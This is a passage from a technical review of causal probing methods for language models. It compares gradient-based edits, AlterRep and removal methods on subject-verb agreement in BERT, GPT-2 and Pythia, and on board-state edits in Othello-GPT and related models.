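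Removal is therefore better evidence that a model depends on a representation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, a study of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They ran five models with and without written reasoning and used an SAE to find features active both times. Then they deleted those features from the run without reasoning and measured how much less likely the original answer became.

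The deletion lowered the answer's probability much more than deleting the same number of other active features at random, and more than a control edit of matched size. Overlap between the two runs was a poor guide to the effect of deletion. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54 percent had an above-median effect, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently from how it is used here, to mean whether the written reasoning reflects the model's actual computation.

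*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions to identify claims that go beyond their evidence. The ranking separates what goes together, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For causal probing, the main claims need different experiments:

| Claim | Supporting experiment | Important control |
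|---|---|---|
| The hidden state encodes the property | A probe predicts the property on new sentences | The same probe on random labels |
| An edit to the representation can steer the model | Setting a new value changes the output as predicted | Random edits of the same size |
| The model normally depends on the representation | Removing it makes the usual answer less likely | Removing as many random directions or features |
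| The model follows a particular causal account | High IIA on new inputs where rival accounts predict different answers | The same method on an untrained model and on arbitrary answers |

Success on one row doesn't imply success on the next. GBIs mainly provide evidence for the second row, because they set a property to a new value. A researcher who wants to claim that the model normally uses the property should also try removing it, and check that the removal didn't cause wider damage.

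### When probes and behaviour disagree

Suppose that after an edit the validation probe labels "boy" as plural, but the model still assigns a higher probability to "locks" than to "lock". The model may not use number there, or it may have a second copy of it. The edit may also have changed only the part of the hidden state that the probe uses, while the model uses a different part.

Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a sentence about "boys" helps distinguish these explanations. If the verb still doesn't change, a better edit at that position is unlikely to help. If it does change, the position matters and the original edit probably missed whatever the model uses there.

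CausalGym illustrates that a direction fitted to read a feature from a model can give little control over the model's behaviour. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference in means and adjusts it to best separate the two classes. On Pythia-6.9B, intervening along the adjusted direction had an effect of only 0.27, compared with 2.91 for the unadjusted difference. However, the adjustment may have been inaccurate, because Arora and colleagues had only 400 training examples per task to estimate how thousands of coordinates vary together.

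In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether the features that matter to a probe also matter to the model. They trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from GPT-2 Small's sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They then increased 116 features one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

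The linear probe's weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of a feature's effect on the model, but only 0.10 with its strength. For a neural network probe, scores based on its gradient had a correlation of −0.03 with direction and 0.20 with strength, and neither was statistically significant. These results are a reason for caution about GBIs, which follow the same kind of gradient. But they come from one small model and one task, and the probes were right only about three quarters of the time.

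The opposite disagreement occurs when the model switches to "lock" but the validation probe still labels "boy" as singular. The edit may have damaged something else, or pushed the model towards the word "lock" without changing the subject's number. Alternatively, the probe may have missed a real change, for example if it is linear and the model encodes number nonlinearly.

A more powerful validation probe can test the last explanation. Trying the same edit with other verbs can test whether it only makes one word more likely. If the edit made the subject plural, it should also turn "is" into "are" and "was" into "were", while leaving choices that don't depend on number, such as "the" or "a" before the next noun, largely unchanged.

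## Experiments on whether gradient-based interventions change behaviour

### Correcting grammar in a recurrent network

Researchers edited language models with a probe's gradient before the term "gradient-based intervention" existed. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used this method to correct agreement errors in an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The network had two layers of 650 units and often chose the wrong verb form when misleading nouns followed the subject. On the sentences it got wrong, probes for the verb's number were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun, so the researchers made their edit there.

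In one experiment, researchers trained four probes on a neural network, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell in each layer. After the network had read the subject, they compared each probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number, took a gradient step of size 0.5 to reduce the error, and let the network read on. Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set has only 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so these gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences.

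One example begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Without the edit, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The edit lowered the log-probability of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and barely changed that of "suggests", from −5.75 to −5.69.

As a control, Giulianelli and colleagues checked that the edit had little effect on how well the network predicted text in general. But they always pushed the network towards the correct grammatical number. They did not report pushing it towards the wrong number, which should have caused more errors, or making a random edit of the same size, which should have had little effect.

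An LSTM is also easy to edit this way because all its information about the subject passes through the states that Giulianelli and colleagues changed. A transformer can attend to the unedited hidden states of earlier words, so an edit at one position may have less effect.

### Changing how BERT parses an ambiguous sentence

Tucker and colleagues tested sentences with two valid readings, like the earlier example in which either the dog alone or the boy and the dog are falling. They edited the hidden states for each sentence towards one reading and, separately, towards the other, at each of 25 layers in a large version of BERT. This comparison is a useful control because both edits start from the same hidden states and use the same procedure, so they should do about the same general damage.

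The edits worked best with a three-layer probe for the distance between words in the grammatical tree. Edits in layers 6 to 14, among others, raised the probability of plural verbs when they were made towards the reading with a joint subject. In layers 4 to 21, these edits raised that probability more than edits towards the singular reading did. The results were similar for 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the gap takes an adverb such as "immediately" under one reading and a noun or pronoun such as "she" under the other. Edits made with a linear distance probe had weaker effects.

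Tucker and colleagues also tried a probe that predicts each word's depth in the syntax tree. The probe was accurate, but using it to edit the hidden states had no consistent effect on the model's predictions.

They then repeated the experiment on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by "Who was desperate?" The answer could include the women or only the men. The probes were accurate on this model too, and after the edits they gave the intended parse. But the model's answers hardly changed, and the choice of layer affected them more than the choice of parse.

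Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use syntax to answer, but they acknowledge that the result doesn't prove it. The model may use syntax in a form that the distance probe misses. The depth probe failed on the original BERT even though edits with the distance probe had shown that the same model does respond to syntax, so one probe's failure doesn't rule out that a model uses syntax.

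The positive results also have limits. The 243 sentences about falling dogs and similar scenes come from a single template with three choices in each of five slots, so they are less varied than 243 separately written sentences would be. For these sentences, Tucker and colleagues rescaled the probabilities over just five words: "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as". This measure can't detect an edit that pushes the model towards some other word.

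### Switching off relations between words

Davies and colleagues made much smaller edits, using FGSM with ε = 0.1 on the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa. For each of the 14 relations between words, they averaged results over ten randomly initialised two-layer probes. Their competence score is highest when only edits to the relevant relation change predictions.

Average competence was 0.381 for BERT and 0.334 for RoBERTa, both far above 0.071, the score of a model whose predictions always change. Thirteen of the 14 edits for each prompt target irrelevant relations, so they should leave the top prediction unchanged. The averages imply that only 33 to 41 percent of BERT's top predictions and 28 to 36 percent of RoBERTa's stayed the same after those edits.

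The irrelevant edits therefore replaced roughly 60 to 70 percent of the top predictions. Davies and colleagues conclude that both models rely partly on irrelevant associations between words, which could explain why small changes to a prompt often change their answers. But an edit aimed at an irrelevant relation may also have damaged the relevant one. The relations also overlap, since knowing that a tree has leaves is evidence that it is a plant. The competence score can't distinguish between these explanations.

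Davies and colleagues also report that, across the 14 tasks, the gap in competence between BERT and RoBERTa correlated with the gap in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.508 (p = 0.064). This is weak evidence, because with only 14 tasks the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to about 0.8. The correlation concerns differences between two models, so it doesn't show that more competent models are more accurate in general. The two models had almost identical average accuracy, 0.3099 for BERT and 0.3094 for RoBERTa, despite their different competence scores.

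### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Board games allow a stricter test because the rules determine exactly what a model should do after an edit. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and 512 numbers in each hidden state. Its training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time.

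To test whether the model tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained two-layer probes to read each square as black, white or empty. They then chose a disc and used gradient descent to change the hidden state at the latest move until the probe read that disc as the opposite colour. Their update rule does not limit the size of the edit. If the model uses the board, its predictions should switch to the moves that would be legal with that disc reversed. If the edit also damaged the model's representation of other squares, its predictions would tend to contain more mistakes.

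They edited the fourth layer and then every later layer, five in all. Repeating the edit matters because later layers can still draw on the hidden states of earlier moves, which carry information about the original board. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's old colour after the first edit, but the change held once they repeated the edit in later layers. The intervention worked less well if it started too early, because the early layers don't yet encode the board reliably, or too late, because the model then had too few layers left to work out the new legal moves.

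Li and colleagues counted errors by taking the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Each illegal move in that list counts as an error, as does each legal move missing from it. They tested 1,000 edits to boards that can occur in a real game, and 1,000 to boards that cannot:

| Boards tested | Average errors without an edit | Average errors after the edit |
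|---|---|---|
| Possible in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a real game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94 percent of the edits produced none. Success on impossible boards is especially informative because the model can't have memorised the legal moves for them.

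Li and colleagues also tested an early version of the penalty that Davies and colleagues later suggested for protecting non-target properties. Li and colleagues added the losses for the other squares to the objective, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalty did not clearly help when the intervention began at the fifth layer, where the average was 0.22 errors without it and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, with no clear trend.

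### Did the edits need a nonlinear probe?

Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes because linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of squares at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7 percent. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". A linear probe then classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 percent for black and white. Slightly more than half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76 percent. The black/white probe therefore seems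 to have learned little about colour.

A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. A weighted sum with a threshold cannot accept those two combinations and reject the other two, but a small neural network can, which is why the nonlinear probes could translate the model's representation into black and white.

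Nanda and colleagues then edited the model by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the hidden state at every layer. On 1,000 test cases of each kind, this worked at least as well as the gradient edits:

| Edit | Average errors after reversing a disc | Average errors after removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
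| Addition of a linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

So the nonlinear edits worked but weren't necessary. The player to move is fixed for any one hidden state, so if black is about to move, making a disc "black" is the same as making it "mine". The nonlinear probe's gradient may therefore have pointed in roughly the "mine" direction. This makes a successful edit with a nonlinear probe poor evidence that the model's representation is nonlinear.

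The nonlinear probes did have the practical advantage of working even with unsuitable labels. A researcher who used only linear probes for black and white could have concluded that the model barely tracks the board. Nonlinear probes are useful when researchers don't know which categories a model uses for a property. They can then use a linear edit to test whether a simpler description is enough.

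Othello-GPT doesn't always seem to need the full board state to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the model often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read every square. The linear edits still worked on these positions, reducing average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Editing was less effective for another property, whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting the direction for that property reduced average errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

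### Later tests on board games and moving discs

Later work supports the linear result for the standard game. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) used probes that represent squares and colours separately and then combine them. Edits made with either these probes or ordinary linear ones produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, the researchers tuned the strength of the edits separately for each test case, which makes low errors easier to achieve.

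An edit's direction doesn't have to be exact to work. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports edits on models trained on more than one version of Othello. Edits made with a linear probe trained on one version could control predictions in another nearly as well as edits made with that version's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board layout from seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, with up to 99 percent accuracy. So many kinds of model can encode the board, but the next experiment shows that recovering it may reveal little about whether an edit will work.

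Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, kept the architecture and training procedure the same and changed the world the model learned about. Besides standard Othello, they used three simpler versions. In one, a player may place a disc beside any disc of their own colour. In another, trapped discs don't flip. The third makes both changes. They also built Rayworld, where two discs drift across a flat space and the model sees only a row of pixels, one for each ray of light the simulator traces.

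They compared three ways of editing:

- **Linear edit:** the smallest change that gives a linear probe the desired output, at one layer.
- **Gradient edit:** 100 gradient steps through a small neural network probe, repeated at each later layer.
- **Inverse map:** a network that takes the desired state of the world and produces a complete hidden state to replace the original one.

The table shows their edit index, which covers only the part of the output that should change. A score of +1 means the output matches the edited world, and −1 means it matches the original. They count an edit as successful if it scores at least +0.4 and reduces the error over the whole output by at least a quarter. A probe skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a fixed guess.

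| World | Linear probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays, exact positions | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
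| Rayworld, 5 rays, exact positions | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, positions in 14 bins | 0.926 | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

A probe's accuracy doesn't predict whether edits based on it will work. Probes were perfectly accurate in the version of Othello where every edit failed. Each square in that version always receives the same colour, so the model never needs to represent colour separately from position and may have no separate representation of colour for an edit to change.

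The version with adjacent placement and no flipping is more troubling for causal probing. Legal moves there depend on the colours of the discs, and the model predicts moves almost as well as possible, so it must use information about colour. Yet the gradient edit did not change its predictions. A researcher who trusted that result would have wrongly concluded that the model does not use colour. Brodjian and colleagues changed the predictions, with an index of +0.86, by fitting the inverse map to a single point in the game. Linear and gradient edits still failed with probes fitted at that same point.

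In Rayworld, the probes could read each disc's position, but linear and gradient edits based on exact positions failed, and only the inverse map succeeded. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the model never uses the positions themselves. It seems to shift the recent frames and gradually sharpen a picture of the next one, and the inverse map works by approximating that unfinished picture. They tested this by training a model to predict each frame from a viewpoint revealed only after it had formed its hidden state, so that one hidden state had to work for every viewpoint. In the 8-ray world, this raised the gradient edit's index from −0.07 to +0.42 and the linear edit's from +0.21 to +0.55.

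Brodjian and colleagues' results also complicate the earlier advice to edit several layers. Nanda and colleagues had found that editing too few layers left Othello-GPT's predictions unchanged. In the newer Othello model, a linear edit to one middle layer was enough to change them, but edits after the middle layers failed. Brodjian and colleagues think that the middle layers compress the game into a board, and that later layers then compute the legal moves from that board without using the move history.

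Evidence from chess is mixed. Brodjian and colleagues cite Adam Karvonen's 2024 experiments, in which edits made a chess model choose moves that were legal on the edited board. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that, in its chess models, the gradient of a board probe was almost perpendicular to the gradient of the next-move prediction. A small step along either gradient therefore barely changes the other output. Training the model and the probe together did not align the gradients, so even a jointly trained probe may be a poor guide to what the model uses.

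### Where behaviour followed the edit

The probes were accurate in both the successful and the failed experiments. In the clearest successes, the model had to work out the property to do its task, and the edit changed the property where the model used it. In the LSTM, the edit changed the only states that carried information about the subject forward. In standard Othello, it changed either several layers or the layer where the model's representation of the board formed. The failures in question answering, Rayworld and simplified Othello are consistent with the idea that a probe can read a property in a form that the model doesn't use, although the question-answering result has other possible explanations.

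Editing along a nonlinear gradient had little advantage over a simpler linear edit. The two performed about equally on standard Othello, and the linear edit did better with adjacent placement. The gradient edit did better in Rayworld when the probes sorted positions into bins. With 128 rays and 3,736 bins, it scored +0.31, compared with −0.31 for the linear edit, but +0.31 is still below Brodjian and colleagues' standard for success.

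The successful edits also differ in how strong their evidence is. In Othello, the model had to produce a particular set of legal moves, which accidental damage is unlikely to achieve. Tucker and colleagues could compare opposite edits, while Davies and colleagues relied mainly on how much the predictions changed. In all of these settings, a failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. An edit along a probe's gradient can do nothing even when the model depends on the property and the probe reads it almost perfectly, as happened in simplified Othello.

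## The comparison of six methods across five models

An edit in those experiments could have failed because the model doesn't use the property, or because the edit never properly changed it. Canby and colleagues tested for the second possibility by scoring each edit with validation probes, as well as examining the model's predictions. They compared six interventions on subject-verb agreement: three GBIs (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack), the reflection method AlterRep, and two removal methods, INLP and RLACE. The final version of the study covers BERT, GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) and three models from the Pythia research family, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

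GBIs were the most reliable methods in almost every model and layer. The main exception was the end of BERT, and the first version of the study examined only BERT's last layer.

### Scores in the last layer

The table compares FGSM with AlterRep in each model's last layer. Each number is the method's reliability at the strength setting where it scored best.

| Model | FGSM | AlterRep | FGSM's lead |
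|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.552 | 0.835 | −0.283 |
| GPT-2 | 0.958 | 0.427 | +0.531 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.934 | 0.717 | +0.217 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.920 | 0.597 | +0.323 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.951 | 0.519 | +0.432 |

Because neither completeness nor selectivity can exceed 1, a reliability of 0.92 requires both to be at least 0.85. FGSM therefore scored at least 0.85 on both in all four models other than BERT. It nearly always changed the subject's grammatical number and mostly left the neighbouring noun's number unchanged. AlterRep's reliability on GPT-2 was 0.427, so at least one of its two scores was 0.427 or lower.

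In the Pythia models, AlterRep's score falls as the model grows, while FGSM's hardly changes. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in these results that AlterRep would match FGSM in larger models. One of the removal methods also scores higher than AlterRep in every model except BERT.

These gaps are much too large to come from the choice of test sentences. On BERT, the standard errors for all six methods are below 0.002. But these errors don't include the variation from retraining the probes from a different random start, so small differences between methods are less reliable than the reported precision implies.

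### Why FGSM did badly on BERT

For BERT's last layer, the scores of all six methods break down as follows:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 | α = 0.1 |
| FGSM | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 | ε = 0.112 |
| AutoAttack | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 | ε = 0.112 |
| PGD | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 | ε = 0.112 |
| INLP | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 | 8 directions |
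| RLACE | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 | 33 directions |

Low selectivity limited FGSM's reliability more than incompleteness did. With perfect completeness and the same selectivity, its reliability would have risen only from 0.552 to 0.571. With the same completeness and AlterRep's selectivity, it would have risen to 0.79.

A selectivity of 0.399 is lower than an edit would get by erasing the neighbouring noun's number altogether. Such an edit would leave the validation probe at 50-50 and score at least 0.5 under the scoring formula. To score lower, an edit has to push the probe towards the wrong answer in many sentences.

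One way to do that is to change both nouns together. In about 15,000 of the 50,000 test sentences that have a neighbouring noun, the two nouns differ in number, so the neighbour already has the number that the edit is meant to give the subject. An edit that always made the neighbour match the subject's new number would leave the neighbour unchanged in that 30 percent of sentences and, with a fully confident probe, would score about 0.30. The three GBIs scored between 0.37 and 0.40, so on BERT they may often have changed "keys" along with "boy". A researcher using these edits couldn't tell a model that follows the subject from one that follows the nearest noun.

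PGD did worse than FGSM at the same ε, which is odd because PGD is normally the stronger attack. FGSM moves every coordinate by the full ε, while PGD can reverse direction in some coordinates as the gradient changes, so its edits may have been smaller. PGD may also have fitted the interventional probe more closely, in ways that did not carry over to the validation probe. The scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a method that is better at attacking one probe doesn't necessarily produce better edits.

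The removal methods had the opposite weakness. For a property with two values, INLP's completeness of 0.331 means the validation probe still gave the likelier value an average probability of about 0.83. Part of the shortfall could come from the probe's bias towards singular subjects, which could limit even perfect removal to a completeness of 0.6. But INLP scored far below 0.6, so it probably left a good deal of usable information behind.

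AlterRep's perfect completeness is surprising given its settings. Canby and colleagues used α = 0.1, while the paper that introduced the method used α = 4. With α = 0.1 and weight vectors scaled to length 1, AlterRep would flip the relevant part of the hidden state but shrink it to a tenth of its size, which should leave many subjects close to the probe's boundary. The implementation may not have scaled the weights this way, in which case the two α values aren't directly comparable. Anyone reproducing the AlterRep scores should check how the code scales the weights before copying the value of α.

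### BERT's other layers

AlterRep was the most reliable method only in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. GBIs were the most reliable in BERT's earlier layers and in most layers of the other models.

Canby and colleagues offered two explanations for AlterRep's success when they had results only for BERT's last layer. The first is that edits based on a linear probe should cause less disturbance because, as Hewitt and Liang argue, such a probe is too simple to memorise accidental patterns in its training data. The second is that hidden states may become more linear towards the end of a network, which would suit a linear method. Under both explanations, AlterRep should also do well in the last layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, but it lost there by a wide margin, so at best they explain something specific to BERT.

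BERT differs from the other four models in where the edit takes place. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, and the researcher edits the hidden state of the mask that stands for the missing verb. GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right and predict each word from the hidden state of the word before it. After "the boy with the keys", they predict the verb from the hidden state of "keys", so the researcher edits that state. The non-target property is the number of "keys", so it belongs to the same word whose state is edited, whereas in BERT this information has to reach the mask from another position.

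A model may encode a word's own number more robustly than a neighbour's, which would make it harder for a GBI to disturb. This could explain why FGSM was so much more selective outside BERT, but no one has tested the explanation, and it doesn't account for AlterRep getting worse. It also can't be a general rule for models that read left to right, because Khorasani and colleagues found AlterRep well ahead on the same agreement data in Llama 3, at 0.774 against 0.424 for FGSM and 0.469 for PGD.

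### How the conclusions changed

The study has at least three versions, which support different advice. The first, *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and tested only BERT's last layer. Its subtitle referred to "the plight of nullifying interventions" (removal methods), and it concluded that these might not be an effective approach to causal probing at all. It also found that AlterRep, the only linear counterfactual method tested, had the best balance of completeness and selectivity.

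Canby and colleagues revised the paper under its current title, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, and added BERT's other layers. AlterRep's advantage now appeared only in the late layers, but they still tested only BERT. The version with five models dates from October 2025, and they published it that December at a conference in Mumbai. According to its abstract, nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions". Its main findings no longer include the warning about removal methods.

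The last two versions of the paper share a title, so a citation dated 2024 could refer to the conclusions of either. A claim that linear edits are more reliable, or that counterfactual edits always beat removal, probably comes from the results for BERT alone.

The change matters most for removal methods. The workshop version emphasized the gap between AlterRep, which scored 0.835, and INLP, which scored 0.464 with the same set of linear probes. Canby and colleagues took this as a sign that removal itself was at fault. If so, the problem should appear in every model, but in each of the other four, a removal method was more reliable than AlterRep.

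Removal can still be incomplete, because a method can score better on reliability by doing less damage, even if it leaves much of the target property in place. But the ranking of counterfactual edits above removal doesn't hold in general, and the BERT evidence for it was weaker than it seemed. On BERT, INLP's reliability was only 0.045 below PGD's. The large difference was in completeness, where the two kinds of method have different targets.

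In every version of the paper, all six methods became more complete and less selective as the interventions grew stronger, at least up to a point. On BERT, a large enough ε gave the GBIs nearly perfect completeness, but no value of ε raised their reliability above 0.552.

### What the edits did to the verbs

Canby and colleagues also checked whether edits to the last layer changed BERT's choice of verb form. Before any edit, BERT gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 98.62 percent of the test sentences. They measured each edit's effect by subtracting the accuracy after the edit from this figure.

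AlterRep reduced accuracy to nearly zero at most values of α, so BERT almost always preferred the wrong verb form. A counterfactual edit should do this, because that form is correct for the subject's new number. Accuracy this low means that the verb followed the edit, since general damage to the model would not lower accuracy as far. A model that chose between the two forms at random would still be right half the time, and one that always chose the plural would be right 30 percent of the time.

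GBIs could reduce accuracy just as far, but only with ε above 0.112, the value at which they were most reliable. At those higher values, their completeness was nearly perfect but their selectivity was much lower. In a plot of the effect on accuracy against reliability, the curve for a GBI bends back, and the largest effects occur below maximum reliability. Choosing ε by its effect on the model's behaviour would therefore lead to a less reliable edit. The result would also look more convincing than it is, because the reader would see a large change in the verbs but not the damage to the other noun.

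The removal methods behaved less consistently. INLP's effect on accuracy grew as its reliability improved. RLACE had about the same effect at settings with quite different scores. Canby and colleagues attribute this to noise in RLACE's search when it deletes many directions.

They conclude that more complete and more reliable methods have a greater effect on behaviour. This is convincing for comparisons between different strengths of one method. Comparisons between counterfactual edits and removal are less informative, because removal should have a smaller effect even when both work perfectly. Perfect removal should leave the model guessing, which would lower BERT's accuracy by about 49 points. If the model instead fell back on singular verbs, it would still be right 70 percent of the time, and accuracy would drop by only 29 points. A perfect counterfactual edit should lower accuracy by almost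 99 points.

Testing behaviour only in the last layer also makes it easier for the probe results to match the model's verb predictions. By then the model has nearly finished computing its verb prediction, which reveals the subject's number. A probe based only on which verb form BERT rated more likely would identify the subject's number 98.62 percent of the time. The validation probe for the subject may rely at least partly on this prediction. If so, an edit could get a high completeness score by making plural verbs more likely, without changing any separate representation of whether "boy" is singular.

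Editing the last layer keeps the model from recovering the original number from other words, but it leaves the results for earlier layers without a behavioural check. GBIs scored best in those earlier layers, but the scores came from probes that read the edited layer. The Othello and Rayworld experiments show that editing a property can leave a model's behaviour unchanged even when probes read that property very well. The workshop version suggests an intermediate test, running validation probes on the layers after the edited one to see whether the change persists before looking at the verbs.

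### Replacing the validation probes

The main results use neural networks as validation probes. This could favour GBIs, whose interventional probes are also neural networks, chosen from the same range of sizes. Two networks trained on similar data may learn similar decision boundaries, so an edit designed to change one network's prediction could be more likely to change the other's.

Canby and colleagues checked this by repeating the evaluation on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. If the similarity between networks had caused the GBIs' lead, linear probes should have reduced that lead. On BERT, the GBIs' scores hardly changed. AlterRep became less selective, so its lead over the GBIs in the late layers shrank. The removal methods became more complete but less selective, and their overall reliability rose slightly. The ranking of methods in each layer stayed much the same.

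These shifts occur because a linear edit changes exactly the kind of information a linear probe uses. A neural network can also use other traces of the neighbouring noun's number, so its output changes less when a linear edit disturbs some of them. For the same reason, it can detect traces of the subject's number that removal left behind.

For these two models, this is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the type of validation probe. It doesn't cover GPT-2 or the two larger Pythia models, where FGSM's lead over AlterRep was largest. It also doesn't test every way the two sets of probes could share a weakness. Both sets were trained on the same sentences, and a pattern that misleads one linear probe and one neural network could mislead others.

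### How far the results reach

All the scores come from one grammatical task with two binary properties, and an edit could damage many things besides the number of the neighbouring noun. FGSM's score of 0.958 on GPT-2 shows that it left the number of "keys" mostly intact. The edited hidden state could still have lost the tense of the verb, or most of what the sentence was about, without affecting the score.

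The behavioural measure wouldn't detect this either, because it compares only the two forms of one verb. Anyone who uses a GBI because of these results should also check its effect on unrelated words.

Selectivity depends on the 17 percent of test sentences that have a neighbouring noun. Only about 5 percent of the test set has two nouns that differ in number, and these sentences best separate a careful edit from a crude one. There are about 15,000 of them, enough for precise averages, but the overall score gives more weight to the easier majority in which both nouns are singular. Separate scores for the sentences whose nouns differ in number would be more useful to someone studying how models handle misleading nouns.

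On the two largest Pythia models, Canby and colleagues tested only three of the six methods: FGSM, AlterRep and one kind of removal. The claim that GBIs lead in models with more than a billion parameters therefore rests only on FGSM. It may well extend to PGD and AutoAttack, which scored close to FGSM on BERT.

For someone choosing an intervention, the variation between models is more important than any method's average. FGSM's last-layer scores range from 0.552 to 0.958, and AlterRep's from 0.427 to 0.835. A method's good score on GPT-2 would have been a poor guide to its score on BERT. Scoring takes little compute compared with training a model, so it makes sense to score at least one GBI and one linear edit on the model and layer being studied.

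### Whether the model encodes number linearly

Many researchers believe that language models represent properties as directions in the space of hidden states, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds for grammatical number, a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates should be enough to read a word's number, and moving the hidden state along one or a few fixed directions should be enough to change it. Nonlinear edits succeeded in four of the five models, which might seem to count against the hypothesis.

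This is only weak evidence against it, because the GBIs differ from the linear methods both in their probes and in how they edit the hidden state. The comparison included neither FGSM with a linear probe, which is also a linear edit, nor a steering vector made from the difference in means. Either would have helped explain FGSM's lead.

AlterRep can also fail when the property is perfectly linear. Because its formula has no intercept, the reflection can land in the wrong place if all the hidden states in a layer share a large offset. Subtracting the average hidden state before the edit and adding it back afterwards would avoid this. Overlap between the directions for the two nouns can also lower scores, even if both are perfectly linear.

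Other evidence suggests that linear edits can work in the same models. In the CausalGym tests on Pythia-6.9B, the direction of a single linear probe gave the best results once Arora and colleagues had corrected for arbitrary answers, whereas AlterRep's reliability on that model was only 0.519. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that the problem is more likely to be AlterRep than the idea that a direction represents number. The Othello experiments are another reason not to blame linear edits in general, since a simple linear edit matched the nonlinear ones there.

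AlterRep's success in BERT's last layers shows that flipping a few linear directions was enough to change what the validation probe and the verb prediction depended on there. This doesn't prove that the encoding is linear, because the model could also have stored the same information nonlinearly. The edit's selectivity was 0.716, so it still disturbed the other noun.

The results do show that a linear probe doesn't guarantee a selective edit, which was the practical lesson some readers could have taken from the workshop version. To learn about the encoding itself, a researcher would need to change one thing at a time by running FGSM with a linear probe and with a neural network probe on the same layer, tuning ε separately for each, and comparing their reliability and their effect on the verbs. If the neural network's edits were clearly better across several models, that would be evidence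 that a fixed direction misses part of how those models represent number.

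## An independent test on Llama 3 and more grammatical tasks

In May 2026, Khorasani and colleagues reused the validation-probe framework and got a very different ranking. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3, GBIs were less reliable than AlterRep, and the team's own new method was more reliable than both. None of the researchers co-wrote Canby and colleagues' paper, so this is an independent check, but it isn't an exact replication because the models, probes and settings all differ. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, and Pythia-70M, which is less than half the size of the smallest Pythia model in the earlier comparison.

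### HDMI: a gradient from the model's own output

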